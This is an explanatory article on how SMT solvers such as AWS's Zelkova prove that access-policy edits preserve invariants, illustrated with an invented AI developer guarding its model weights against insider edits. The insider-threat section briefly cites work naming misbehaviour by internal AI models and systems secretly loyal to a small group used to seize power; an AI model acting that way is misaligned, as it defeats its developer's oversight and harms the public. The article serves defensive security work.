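# Automated reasoning to verify that access-policy changes preserve invariants

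## Access policies, policy changes and invariants

An access policy is a machine-readable set of statements that allow or deny requests to a computer system. Organisations that rent computing from a cloud provider write these policies to control which employees, programs and outside parties may read a file, start a server or use an encryption key. Staff edit the policies as projects and people come and go, and a single edit can grant access that nobody intended. Automated reasoning, the field of computer science that builds programs to search for mathematical proofs, can catch such edits. A program translates the policies into logic and checks whether any possible request would break a rule the organisation has set. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses a checker of this kind called Zelkova. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes,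 Bolignano and colleagues, reports that AWS services call Zelkova many millions of times a day.

### Statements, allow and deny

Every request to AWS comes with a request context, the set of facts AWS uses to decide whether to allow it. The context identifies the action, the resource, conditions such as the network address, and the principal, which is the identity making the request. A principal may be a user account, a role or a service. A role is an identity that people or programs assume temporarily to use its permissions, so one person may control several principals.

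A policy is a list of statements, each with an effect (allow or deny) and a description of the requests it applies to. Like the request context, the description covers the principal, action, resource and, optionally, conditions. In an example from AWS, a statement lets a user fetch files from a bucket (a storage container) of confidential data if the user has signed in with multi-factor authentication. If the user signed in without the second factor, the statement does not apply. Names of actions and resources may contain an asterisk, a wildcard that stands for any run of characters, so one short line can cover thousands of files.

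AWS refuses every request by default. A request succeeds only if it matches at least one allow statement and no deny statement, and the order of the statements doesn't matter. AWS (2025) lists one exception to this default, the account's root user, which has full access from the start. However, even the root user needs explicit permission to use an encryption key.

A request can thus be refused because no statement allows it or because a statement denies it, and the second kind of refusal survives later edits better. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* gives a policy that allows all account-management actions whose names begin with "Get" or "List" and denies all those whose names end in "Report". A principal under this policy cannot create new policies until someone adds a statement allowing it. The principal also cannot generate a credential report, and because the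 deny overrides any allow statement in this or any other policy, someone would have to remove the deny to change that.

Organisations seldom rely on a single policy. AWS recognises nine types, five of which matter most for questions about insiders:

- An identity-based policy attaches to a user, group or role and grants it permissions.
- A resource-based policy attaches to a resource, such as a bucket or an encryption key, and grants permissions to the principals it names.
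- A permissions boundary caps what identity-based policies can grant to one user or role.
- A service control policy caps what users and roles in an organisation's accounts may do.
- A resource control policy caps what anyone may do to the resources in those accounts.

Boundaries and control policies grant nothing themselves. They only narrow what the identity-based and resource-based policies grant.

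### An example: the encrypted weights

Consider an invented AI developer that keeps the weights of its best model, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, in a bucket called `weights`. The company encrypts the weight files under a key, K. Downloading a file encrypted in this way takes two permissions on AWS, one to fetch the file from the bucket (GetObject) and one to decrypt with the key (Decrypt). Either permission alone is useless for reading the weights. The company has four roles:

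| Role | Purpose | May fetch from the bucket | May decrypt with K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | Runs training jobs | Yes | No |
| Server | Machine role that runs the model for customers | Yes | Yes |
| KeyAdmin | Manages K, including K's own policy | No | No |
| PolicyAdmin | Edits the identity-based policies of other roles | No | No |

Trainer has access to the bucket because the training jobs need configuration files that the company stores beside the weights and does not encrypt under K. Two people use these roles. Ana trains models and manages the key, so she can act as Trainer and KeyAdmin. Ben maintains the access policies as PolicyAdmin. No person may act as Server.

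The key has a resource-based policy, called a key policy, and the company has kept the standard one. AWS's *Default key policy* explains that key administrators have no permission to decrypt, although they can give themselves that permission by rewriting the key policy. It also explains that the standard policy lets identity-based policies grant use of the key. Without that provision, an identity-based policy allowing decryption would have no effect on K.

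Now the training team receives a new dataset, which arrives encrypted under a separate key, D. The training jobs fail, because Trainer cannot decrypt with D. Ben fixes the problem by adding one statement to Trainer's identity-based policy:

```
allow   action: Decrypt   resource: key/*
```

The jobs run again. But `key/*` covers every key in the account, including K. Trainer could already fetch the weight files and can now decrypt them, so Ana, or any program running as Trainer, can read the weights. The new line mentions neither the bucket nor K. To notice the problem, a reviewer would have to remember what else Trainer is allowed to do and know that K's key policy lets identity-based policies grant access to K.

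Ben could have made this mistake through ordinary carelessness, such as by copying the line `"Resource": "*"` from one of AWS's sample key policies. The line is harmless there because a key policy governs a single key, but in an identity-based policy it covers all keys.

An AI developer also has reason to fear dishonest edits to its access policies. An insider who can rewrite access rules can take the weights, or use the company's models without colleagues noticing. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, treat employees and contractors with privileged access as one of two main threats from internal models, the other being misbehaviour by the models themselves. They note that a stolen copy leaves the developer's control entirely, so whoever holds it can train the safeguards away. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled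 Coups*, consider a graver motive: a small group with exclusive access to powerful systems, or with systems secretly loyal to it, might use them to seize power. In October 2026, US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The recorder had nothing to do with access policies, but the case drew attention to how widely information circulated inside the company. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the company, that anybody with access to its code could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI responded that the shared code repository does not contain the model weights, and that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls. Such controls give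 little protection against someone who can edit them.

### Policy changes and invariants

A policy change is any edit that can alter which requests the system allows. Examples include rewriting a policy statement, attaching an existing policy to a new role, and adding a user to a group that has its own policies. AWS policies can also depend on tags, which are labels that staff put on resources, so someone with permission to retag a key may be able to change who can use it. Access can also widen when nobody at the company edits anything. The standard permissions for key administrators contain wildcards such as `kms:Put*`, and when AWS introduces a new operation whose name fits the pattern, administrators may use it immediately. A check that runs only after an edit would miss this change.

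An invariant is a statement about access that must be true before and after every policy change. "Trainer may never decrypt with K" is an invariant for the invented company, and Ben's edit breaks it. It covers only one role and one action. A rule that no person may read the weights alone is much harder to write down, partly because policies refer to principals rather than people.

A safety invariant, such as "Trainer may never decrypt with K", forbids some access. It holds if no request is both forbidden and allowed. An availability invariant, such as "Server may always decrypt with K", requires that some access remain open. Without this access, the company's product stops working. The invariant holds if no request is both required and refused. The same method can check both kinds of invariant because both require showing that a certain kind of request does not exist.

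Most of the checks that Backes and colleagues describe concern safety, such as whether strangers can write to a bucket. They also report an availability check: Amazon GuardDuty, a threat-detection service, verifies that a new customer's policy gives it the permissions it needs. Without such a check, a customer can lose control of an encryption key. If the key policy gives access to only one user and somebody deletes that user, nobody can manage the key, and the customer has to ask AWS Support to restore access.

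The rules for allow and deny determine which invariants an edit can break. Adding an allow statement or removing a deny can only enlarge the set of allowed requests, so it can break a safety invariant but never an availability invariant. Adding a deny or removing an allow can only shrink that set, so it can break an availability invariant but never a safety invariant. A policy that refuses every request satisfies every safety invariant, so a company that checked only safety invariants would not catch a change that blocked the requests its product needs.

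### Proof, testing and pattern matching

The program that does the checking is an SMT solver. It decides whether some choice of values makes a logical formula over strings, numbers and bits true. (The initials stand for "satisfiability modulo theories", the theories being the solver's built-in rules for how strings, numbers and so on behave.) To check Ben's statement against the invariant about Trainer, let p, a and r stand for the principal, action and resource of an unknown request, and read ∧ as "and":

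```
p = "Trainer"  ∧  a = "Decrypt"  ∧  r matches "key/*"  ∧  r = "key/K"
```

The conditions up to `r matches "key/*"` describe the requests that Ben's statement allows. The condition `r = "key/K"` narrows them to requests that the invariant forbids. The solver finds that the values Trainer, Decrypt and key/K make the formula true. They form a counterexample, a concrete request that violates the invariant. Ben can read this request to see what went wrong.

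If Ben had named only the dataset's key, the formula would contain both `r = "key/D"` and `r = "key/K"`. No string can equal both, so the solver would find the formula unsatisfiable. That result amounts to a proof that the statement allows no forbidden request, and the solver doesn't have to check each possible request to reach it. A real check has to include every applicable statement in the formula, because another allow statement might give Trainer access to K, and a deny statement might block that access.

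A tester, by contrast, picks a concrete request, submits it to the policy engine or a simulator, and checks the answer. After Ben's edit, a test that Trainer can decrypt the new dataset would correctly pass, and the tester would find the fault only by thinking to try K. If a policy has a condition on the caller's IPv4 address, trying every request would mean testing about 4.3 billion addresses for each combination of principal, action and resource. Backes and colleagues observe that people who try to list all possible requests quickly find it intractable.

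Another common approach is to search the text of policies for suspicious patterns. AWS offers a check that fails any customer-written policy that allows decryption with all keys, so it would catch Ben's original statement. To repair such a policy, AWS advises naming the keys that users need or, for example, allowing only the keys in a particular region (one of the geographical areas into which AWS divides its data centres). If Ben followed that example and the company kept its data in a single region, the revised statement would still cover K and Trainer could still read the weights. The check can also raise false alarms, because it ignores conditions and so fails a statement even if an attached condition makes the access harmless.

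Backes and colleagues call pattern checks unsound because these checks don't fully account for a policy's meaning and can pass a policy that allows a forbidden request. *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning*, a post from inside Amazon on All Things Distributed, draws the same contrast, explaining that Zelkova can make claims about all requests because it uses proof rather than heuristics, pattern matching or simulation. Pattern checks do have one practical advantage over a solver, which can test only the invariants it receives. The AWS check flags a wildcard over all keys even if nobody has specified that K protects something valuable. If nobody at the company had written an invariant about K, Ben's edit would have passed the solver's check.

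## Turning an access policy into a formula a solver can check

The formula that exposed Ben's edit described a single allow statement. A real policy may contain dozens of statements that have conditions on networks, dates and tags, and some of the statements cancel others. Zelkova translates the whole policy into one formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. Zelkova is not open source, as *CloudSec* (2023), a paper on a similar tool, points out. Backes and colleagues published the fullest public account of the translation in 2018.

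### From statements to a formula

Zelkova represents each fact in the request context with a variable: p for the principal, a for the action, r for the resource, and one more for each condition key. A condition key is a named fact that a condition can test, such as the network a request came from. In the formulas below, ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "implies".

A request matches a statement S if its principal, action and resource each equal one of the values the statement lists, and if every condition holds:

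```
⟦S⟧  =  (p = p1 ∨ p = p2 ∨ …)  ∧  (a = a1 ∨ a = a2 ∨ …)
        ∧  (r = r1 ∨ r = r2 ∨ …)  ∧  ⟦O1⟧ ∧ ⟦O2⟧ ∧ …
```

Here p1, p2 and so on are the principals that the statement lists, a1, a2 and so on its actions, r1, r2 and so on its resources, and O1, O2 and so on its conditions. Each condition O consists of an operator such as StringEquals, a key k and a list V of accepted values:

```
⟦O⟧  =  kExists  ∧  ( ⋁ v∈V  op(k, v) )
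```

The variable kExists is true if the request context contains the key at all, and a large ⋁ requires at least one of the alternatives after it to be true. The formula for the whole policy then joins the statements:

```
⟦policy⟧  =  ( ⋁ S∈Allow  ⟦S⟧ )  ∧  ¬( ⋁ S∈Deny  ⟦S⟧ )
```

The left half of the formula requires a matching allow statement and the right half requires that no deny statement matches, so it reproduces AWS's rules, including denying requests by default.

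Other teams use the same construction. *RELIA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) describes a checker for Huawei Cloud, whose policy language is mostly the same as Amazon's, and *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) builds on an equivalent formula. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) keeps Zelkova's translation of single policies as a component of a larger model and reports that the translation had been in production for over seven years. The shape of the formula is therefore uncontroversial, and mistakes are more likely in the details of conditions and wildcards.

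### Students, teaching assistants and exam files

Backes and colleagues illustrate the translation with the files of a university course, cs240. Policy X lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everybody read everything in the course folder but denies students the answers.

```
Policy X
  X0   allow   students   getObject   cs240/Exam.pdf
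  X1   allow   tas        getObject   cs240/Exam.pdf, cs240/Answer.pdf

Policy Y
  Y0   allow   *          getObject   cs240/*
  Y1   deny    students   getObject   cs240/Answer.pdf
```

The translation gives:

```
X0:  p = "students" ∧ a = "getObject" ∧ r = "cs240/Exam.pdf"
X1:  p = "tas" ∧ a = "getObject" ∧ (r = "cs240/Answer.pdf" ∨ r = "cs240/Exam.pdf")
Y0:  a = "getObject" ∧ r matches "cs240/*"
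Y1:  p = "students" ∧ a = "getObject" ∧ r = "cs240/Answer.pdf"
```

X:   X0 ∨ X1
Y:   Y0 ∧ ¬Y1
```

The variable p doesn't appear in Y0 because a lone asterisk matches every principal. Zelkova drops any constraint that every string would satisfy, which Barnett and colleagues list among its optimisations.

Suppose a lecturer wants to replace X with Y and asks whether anybody would lose access. Nobody would if X ⇒ Y is true for every request, meaning that no request satisfies X ∧ ¬Y. The solver can rule out such a request in a few steps. Any request that satisfies X is for either Exam.pdf or Answer.pdf. Both files are in the course folder, so the request also satisfies Y0. It can then fail Y only by satisfying Y1, which would make it a student's request for the answers. But X0 gives students only the exam, and X1 applies only to teaching assistants. Therefore X ∧ ¬Y is unsatisfiable, and Y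 allows everything that X allows.

To check whether anybody would gain access, the lecturer should also look for a request that satisfies Y ∧ ¬X. Policy Y makes the folder public, so there are many such requests. A teaching assistant could fetch `cs240/ClassRoster.pdf`, and a stranger could fetch the answers, because Y1 denies them only to students.

AWS gives a real-looking version of the same mistake. The owner of a bucket wants to keep one account out, and writes an allow statement that applies to every principal except that account. Zelkova's formula for the policy is short:

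```
Resource = "arn:aws:s3:::test-bucket"  ∧  Principal ≠ 11112222333
```

Anybody in the world who isn't the excluded principal satisfies it, including anonymous users. The owner can repair the policy with an explicit deny.

### The weights bucket

The invented AI developer's bucket can have a policy of its own. Suppose it lets Trainer and Server fetch files, and denies every fetch that comes from outside `vpc-lab`, the company's private network within AWS:

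```
W0   allow   Trainer, Server   GetObject   weights/*
W1   deny    *                 GetObject   weights/*
             condition: StringNotEquals, sourceVpc, vpc-lab
```

In the translation, `prefixOf` means that the string on its right begins with the string on its left:

```
W0:  (p = "Trainer" ∨ p = "Server") ∧ a = "GetObject" ∧ "weights/" prefixOf r
W1:  a = "GetObject" ∧ "weights/" prefixOf r ∧ (vpcExists ⇒ vpc ≠ "vpc-lab")
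W:   W0 ∧ ¬W1
```

To check the invariant "nobody fetches a weight file from outside the private network", the company adds the forbidden condition to the formula:

```
W  ∧  ¬(vpcExists ∧ vpc = "vpc-lab")
```

Any request that satisfies W0 is a GetObject request for something in `weights/`. To avoid the deny, it must make the last part of W1 false. That part is false only if the request includes a network and that network is `vpc-lab`. The added condition rules this out, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the invariant holds.

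If the company asks instead whether Trainer can fetch a weight file at all, the solver returns a request from Trainer on `vpc-lab`, which is the access the training jobs use. The formula describes only the bucket's policy, so it can't show whether Trainer can also decrypt the file, which depends on other policies.

### Missing condition keys

The general formula for conditions requires the key to exist, which is right for StringEquals but wrong for StringNotEquals, the operator in W1. A request that arrives over the public internet, for example, has no key identifying a private network. AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* explains that an ordinary condition is false if its key is missing, whereas a condition requiring that the key *not* match is true. The translation of StringNotEquals therefore has to be an implication, which is true whenever vpcExists is false.

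If W1 required the key to exist, the solver would conclude that the deny does not apply to a request with no network, and it would report access that AWS refuses. The company would waste time on a false alarm. The same mistake in an allow statement would be worse, because the solver would miss access that AWS grants.

| If the key is missing | StringEquals (false) | StringNotEquals (true) |
|---|---|---|
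| In an allow statement | The statement grants nothing | The statement can grant access |
| In a deny statement | The statement blocks nothing | The statement can block the request |

Some operators are true for a missing key even though their names suggest a positive match. Backes and colleagues describe two nearly identical policies for an Amazon message queue. Both allow anybody to send a message on the condition that it comes from a particular source, `mytopic`. One policy uses the plain operator ArnEquals (an ARN is Amazon's unique name for a resource). The other adds the prefix ForAllValues, which turns the condition into:

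```
sourceArnExists  ⇒  (sourceArn = "mytopic")
```

The ForAllValues condition is true for a request with no source, so anybody can write to the queue by sending one. Zelkova correctly reports that the plain policy blocks public access and that the ForAllValues policy allows it. A human reviewer could easily mistake the longer operator for the stricter one.

The ForAllValues prefix is for keys that can hold several values, such as the list of tags in a request. It checks that every value is acceptable, so an empty list passes. AWS's *Single-valued vs. multivalued context keys* now warns that ForAllValues can be overly permissive in an allow statement. It tells customers to add a separate check that the key is present, and not to use the prefix with keys that hold only one value. The IfExists suffix has a similar effect. In AWS's example, a condition on the caller's address range and private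 network still returns true if the request contains neither.

The weights bucket could have this problem. If someone replaced the deny with the condition "ForAllValues:StringEquals, sourceVpc, vpc-lab" on W0, Trainer could fetch the files from anywhere on the public internet, even though the policy would appear to confine it to the private network. The solver would find the problem by setting vpcExists to false.

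### Wildcards and regular expressions

Most of Zelkova's formula concerns strings, and most of the difficulty with strings comes from wildcards. Simple patterns become statements about how a string begins, what it contains and how it ends:

| Pattern | Constraint on the string |
|---|---|
| `cs2*/Exam*` | Begins with `cs2` and contains `/Exam` |
| `cs2*/*Exam` | Begins with `cs2`, contains `/` and ends with `Exam` |
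| `*240/*Exam` | Contains `240/` and ends with `Exam` |

Such constraints are quick to solve, but they don't always capture the pattern exactly. The string `abc` begins with `ab` and ends with `bc`, but it doesn't match `ab*bc` because the pattern requires two separate b's. Zelkova excludes such overlapping strings, here by adding the constraint that the string is not `abc`.

The method fails for patterns with more than two asterisks. The pattern `a*b*c*d` would become "begins with a, contains b, contains c and ends with d", which the string `acbd` satisfies even though its b and c are in the wrong order. This error would only produce false alarms in an allow statement, but in a deny statement it would make the analysis unsound, because the formula would count `acbd` as blocked when AWS allows it. Torlak (2026) warns in *SymCert*, a paper on checking policies written in Cedar, another Amazon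 policy language, that testing alone rarely catches subtle encoding mistakes.

Zelkova uses regular expressions for these patterns and for any that contain a question mark, which stands for exactly one character. A regular expression is a more precise notation for patterns, where a dot stands for any character and `.*` for any run of characters. The policy pattern `cs2*/Exam/*/Results/*` becomes `cs2.*/Exam/.*/Results/.*`, which keeps the parts in order.

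Zelkova may also need regular expressions because some policy operators are case-sensitive and others aren't. If every condition on a key ignores case, Zelkova can convert the values to lower case and compare those. But if one condition requires exactly `UpLoads` and another accepts `Uploads` in any capitalisation, converting to lower case would remove the capitals that the first condition checks. Zelkova instead leaves the first condition unchanged and turns the second into `[uU][pP][lL][oO][aA][dD][sS]`, which accepts either case of each letter.

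### Network addresses

An IPv4 address is a sequence of 32 bits, usually written as four numbers between 0 and 255. Policies describe ranges of addresses by their leading bits. The range 11.22.33.0/24 contains every address whose first 24 bits agree with 11.22.33.0, so the last number can be anything. Zelkova treats the address as a bit vector, a fixed-length row of bits, and clears the bits that don't matter before comparing:

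```
11.22.33.0/24:   ipExists  ∧  (ip & 0xFFFFFF00) = 0x0B162100
11.22.0.0/16:    ipExists  ∧  (ip & 0xFFFF0000) = 0x0B160000
```

The constants are in hexadecimal, where 0B, 16 and 21 stand for 11, 22 and 33. The operation & keeps the bits under an F and sets those under a 0 to zero. A solver can prove from these two lines that every address in the /24 range also lies in the /16 range, without listing any addresses.

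Counting addresses is harder, because SMT solvers look for one satisfying request and don't normally count them all. AWS needed a count for Block Public Access, a feature that stops customers from accidentally opening resources to the public. One company may own millions of addresses, so AWS decided to treat a policy as public only if it admits more than 16,777,216 addresses, the size of a /8 range. D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024) solved the problem in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* by grouping addresses that a policy treats alike.

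In their example, a user named Alice may connect from 14.0.0.0/7 and one named Bob from 20.0.0.0/7, while a deny statement blocks 14.0.0.0/8. The ranges divide the relevant addresses into three groups:

| Group | Number of addresses | Does the policy allow any request? |
|---|---|---|
| 14.0.0.0/8 | 16,777,216 | No, the deny blocks Alice here |
| 15.0.0.0/8 | 16,777,216 | Yes, from Alice |
| 20.0.0.0/7 | 33,554,432 | Yes, from Bob |

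The formula tests one representative address from each group and adds up the sizes of the groups whose address passes. The total here is 50,331,648 addresses, so the policy counts as public. In an evaluation on 700,000 real policies containing IP addresses, the method answered within three seconds for 99.999% of them.

### Why the problem is hard in theory and usually quick in practice

Backes and colleagues state that the wildcards make Zelkova's problem PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves such a problem quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

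The difficulty arises when one string has to match some patterns and avoid others. A solver could build the string one character at a time, tracking its position in each pattern. Storing these positions takes little memory, but the number of possible combinations of positions multiplies with every added pattern. Ten patterns with ten positions each can produce up to ten billion combinations, and in a bad case the solver has to explore a large share of them.

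Real policies rarely come close to this. Wang and colleagues explain why by grouping strings into classes, as D'Antoni and colleagues do with addresses. If a policy tests a user's identifier only against `fall25/*` and `fall25/stu*`, every identifier falls into one of three classes: those that begin with `fall25/stu`, those that begin with `fall25/` and continue differently, and the rest. The solver needs to consider only one identifier from each class. Across 506 real policies from Huawei Cloud, no string variable needed more than 12 classes, and in 97% of cases five or fewer were enough. Customers tend to write a few patterns that seldom overlap, and many contain no wildcard.

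The policy language also helps because it has no loops, no arithmetic, and no way to mix numbers with strings, for instance by testing a string's length. A formula therefore consists mostly of separate tests on separate variables.

Even so, individual solvers can fail on policies that look ordinary. *CloudSec* describes "performance cliffs" in policies with only one string component. At Huawei, Z3, a widely used solver from Microsoft, failed to finish within three seconds on 26% of real policies. Wang and colleagues also built ten deliberately difficult policies, each combining long chains of wildcards. Z3 solved one within ten seconds, and two other leading solvers, CVC4 and CVC5, solved none. After the researchers replaced the string patterns with class numbers, each solver solved eight.

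### Several solvers at once

Zelkova runs several solvers in parallel and takes the first answer, because a formula that one solver fails to solve may be easy for another. The 2018 version used Z3, CVC4 and Z3AUTOMATA, an extension of Z3 that Amazon wrote for regular expressions.

Amazon wrote its own string solver because existing ones were unreliable at matching patterns. *Model Checking Regular Language Constraints* (Cox and Leasure, 2017) observes that developers of string solvers had focused mostly on equations between strings joined end to end, a more general problem than pattern matching. Solvers designed for these equations sometimes do badly on matching alone. Backes and colleagues give a small example in which the solver must decide whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. No string does, because the first asterisk in the second pattern can absorb the extra b, but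 neither Z3 nor CVC4 could determine this. After a small change in how Zelkova wrote a formula, they also might never finish a problem they had previously solved quickly.

Z3AUTOMATA converts each regular expression into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one character at a time, then accepts or rejects it. The solver can combine automata to represent "matches this pattern but not that one", then search for a path from the starting state to an accepting state. The characters along such a path form a string that meets the conditions. The search always ends because the number of states is finite, but the automata can become very large.

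Backes and colleagues counted which solver finished first on two million randomly chosen checks:

| Solver | Fastest on 1,000,000 unsatisfiable formulas | Fastest on 1,000,000 satisfiable formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 965,092 | 959,543 |
| CVC4 | 34,908 | 39,932 |
| Z3AUTOMATA | 0 | 525 |

Z3AUTOMATA never won on an unsatisfiable formula because, in the researchers' experience, the contradiction was always among the simple constraints. For example, a formula that requires the action to be both GetObject and PutObject has no solution, however complicated its wildcards are. But to find a satisfying request, a solver has to meet every constraint, including the difficult ones. When the formula describes forbidden access, such a request is a violation. Z3AUTOMATA's 525 wins were therefore useful, particularly because the other solvers often failed to finish on those formulas.

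By 2024 Zelkova used Z3, CVC4, its successor CVC5, and NFA2SAT, a newer string solver. AWS had intended to replace CVC4 with CVC5, but early versions of CVC5 timed out on some formulas that CVC4 could solve, so AWS kept both. NFA2SAT limits the length of each string and converts the bounded problem into a formula over true-or-false variables. If that formula has no solution, NFA2SAT raises the limits and tries again. *Solving String Constraints with Concatenation Using SAT* (Lotz, Goel and colleagues, 2024) explains that NFA2SAT reports "unsatisfiable" only once the limits exceed the length that the shortest solution could have. An older policy checker by Hughes and Bultan also bounded its search but had no such guarantee, so Backes and colleagues call it unsound.

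In D'Antoni and colleagues' address-counting evaluation of the new line-up, about 199,000 of the 700,000 policies produced a nontrivial formula. NFA2SAT was fastest on 105,948 of these, CVC5 on 92,412, CVC4 on 403 and Z3 on 241. The figures show how much the best choice of solver depends on the type of question. They don't show that Z3 has become slower at the questions it dominated in 2018, because this evaluation tested only questions about address counts.

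### Query volume and the answer "unknown"

In 2018 Zelkova answered 99% of one million randomly selected policy questions within 160 milliseconds, including the time to read the policies and build the formula. AWS services called it a few million to tens of millions of times a day. By 2022 the number of solver queries had reached a billion a day, up from about a thousand five years earlier. One call to Zelkova can generate several solver queries, so the 2018 calls and 2022 queries aren't directly comparable. Usage grew partly because AWS began to recheck customers' policies automatically whenever they changed, and periodically in between.

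Zelkova returns "unknown" if a policy contains something it can't translate or if the solvers run out of time. The calling service then has to proceed without a proof or a counterexample. Block Public Access allows three seconds and treats the policy as public if the check times out. This keeps the check sound, but if a new solver version is slower on one formula, legitimate users can lose access to a resource whose policy hasn't changed. In the evaluation by D'Antoni and colleagues, only 7 of the 700,000 policies timed out with the better of their two encodings.

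## Proving that a changed policy grants no new access

A solver can check an edited policy even if nobody has written an invariant for it. It compares the new version with the old one, as in the example of the course files. Let O be the formula for the old policy and N the formula for the new one. The edit grants new access if some request satisfies:

```
N  ∧  ¬O
```

If no request satisfies this formula, the edit opens nothing. Any request that does satisfy it is a counterexample.

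A policy is less or equally permissive than another if the other allows every request that it allows. An unsatisfiable `N ∧ ¬O` therefore proves that the new policy is less or equally permissive than the old one. To find out whether anybody loses access, the solver checks the reverse formula, `O ∧ ¬N`. Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies*, combine the two answers into four outcomes:

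| Can a request satisfy N ∧ ¬O? | Can a request satisfy O ∧ ¬N? | The new policy is | Cases among 546 edited policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Less permissive | 50 |
| Yes | No | More permissive | 308 |
| No | No | Equivalent | 156 |
| Yes | Yes | Incomparable | 32 |

The last column comes from an experiment on 29 policies that customers had posted on AWS forums. The researchers edited these automatically by replacing lists with wildcards, removing conditions, and turning deny statements into inverted allow statements. Most of the edits widened access because the researchers designed them to. The 32 incomparable policies would be the hardest for a reviewer to judge. Each one can look stricter because it refuses something the original allowed, but it also allows something the original refused.

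### Why a text comparison misleads

Reviewers usually read a diff, which lists the lines that an edit added and removed. Suppose someone at the invented AI developer tidies the policy on the weights bucket by deleting the deny statement:

```
    W0   allow   Trainer, Server   GetObject   weights/*
-   W1   deny    *                 GetObject   weights/*
-                condition: StringNotEquals, sourceVpc, vpc-lab
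```

The diff contains only deletions, but the edit opens access. The old policy was W0 ∧ ¬W1 and the new one is W0, so the comparison simplifies to:

```
N ∧ ¬O   =   W0 ∧ ¬(W0 ∧ ¬W1)   =   W0 ∧ W1
```

The solutions are the requests that W1 blocked and W0 allows. One is a request from Trainer for a weight file over the public internet.

Adding a condition to a deny statement can grant new access. In a forum exchange that Eiers and colleagues describe, a policy allowed everyone to read a bucket but also denied everyone, so nobody could read it. The corrected version added a condition that limited the deny statement to users not on a list, which gave the listed users access.

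A large diff may also leave access unchanged. If someone split W0 into two statements, one for Trainer and one for Server, the diff would show several changed lines, but both formulas would be unsatisfiable.

### Change-impact analysis in Margrave

Researchers were comparing policies in this way long before Zelkova. In *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (2005), Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues imagine a company that finds sensitive information on its public website. An administrator quickly edits the policy, reloads the page and sees that the information is gone, but still doesn't know what else the edit changed. The researchers built a tool called Margrave to find out, and named the method change-impact analysis.

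Margrave turns each policy written in XACML, a standard policy language, into a decision diagram. The diagram works like a flow chart of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, such as "Is the requester a student?" and "Is the action Assign?". Every path ends in one of four results: permit, deny, not applicable (no rule covers the request), or excluded. "Excluded" marks combinations that the user has set Margrave to ignore, such as a person who is both a student and a faculty member.

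To compare two policies, Margrave follows both diagrams at once and labels the end of each path with the old result and the new one. Each policy has four possible results, so there are sixteen possible pairs. A user can then list, for example, every combination of attributes whose result changed from "not applicable" to "permit".

Fisler and colleagues tried this on a university's grading rules. Faculty could view and assign both internal grades and the final external grades, and students could receive external grades. The university then added teaching assistants, who were supposed to handle only internal grades, but a careless edit gave them the same rights as faculty. Margrave listed eight changes that granted access, one for each combination of grade type (internal or external), action (view or assign), and whether the teaching assistant was also a student. Four of the eight involved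 external grades, so an attentive administrator would spot the mistake without having written any rule about external grades.

Margrave took about two seconds to read the access policy of a working conference-management system, which had 50 yes-or-no variables, and two milliseconds to compare two versions of the policy.

A decision diagram describes every change at once, whereas an SMT solver returns one counterexample at a time. But Margrave has a variable only for each value that a policy mentions, and the 2005 version did not handle complex conditions or hierarchical resources. AWS policies contain wildcards and conditions on strings and addresses, so they need the richer formulas that SMT solvers accept. Amazon's Cedar language also has a tool that uses a solver to compare policies.

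### The three checks in IAM Access Analyzer

AWS customers can run such comparisons themselves through IAM Access Analyzer, a service that examines access policies (IAM stands for Identity and Access Management). It offers three "custom policy checks" based on automated reasoning:

| Check | Inputs | A pass means |
|---|---|---|
| CheckNoNewAccess | An existing policy, a new policy, and their type | The new policy allows nothing that the existing one refuses |
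| CheckAccessNotGranted | A policy, its type, and a list of actions, resources or both | The policy allows none of the listed access |
| CheckNoPublicAccess | A resource-based policy and the type of resource | The policy does not make that type of resource public |

The policy type is either identity-based or resource-based. Each check returns PASS or FAIL, a message, and a list of reasons that can identify the statement responsible. According to AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess*, PASS means that the updated policy allows no new access, while FAIL means only that it might allow some. The response has no field for a counterexample, so the customer has to work out which request caused the failure.

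AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* demonstrates CheckNoNewAccess with a policy on virtual servers. The existing policy lets users start and stop a server if its Owner tag matches their user name. The new policy omits that condition:

```
existing   allow   StartInstances, StopInstances
                   condition: the Owner tag equals the caller's user name
new        allow   StartInstances, StopInstances
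```

A customer compares them with this command:

```
aws accessanalyzer check-no-new-access
    --existing-policy-document file://existing.json
    --new-policy-document file://new.json
    --policy-type IDENTITY_POLICY
```

The result is FAIL. In the notation used above, the formula for the new access is:

```
(a = "StartInstances" ∨ a = "StopInstances")
   ∧  ¬(ownerExists ∧ owner = username)
```

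It has many solutions. Ana could stop a server tagged with Ben's name, or one with no Owner tag at all.

CheckAccessNotGranted needs only one policy. In AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer Update*, a customer wants to protect a trail, which is a record of activity kept by AWS's CloudTrail service:

```
aws accessanalyzer check-access-not-granted
    --policy-document file://ct.json
    --access resources="(name of the trail)"
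    --policy-type IDENTITY_POLICY
```

The check fails and points to the statement at position 0, the first in the policy. After the customer fixes the policy, the check passes.

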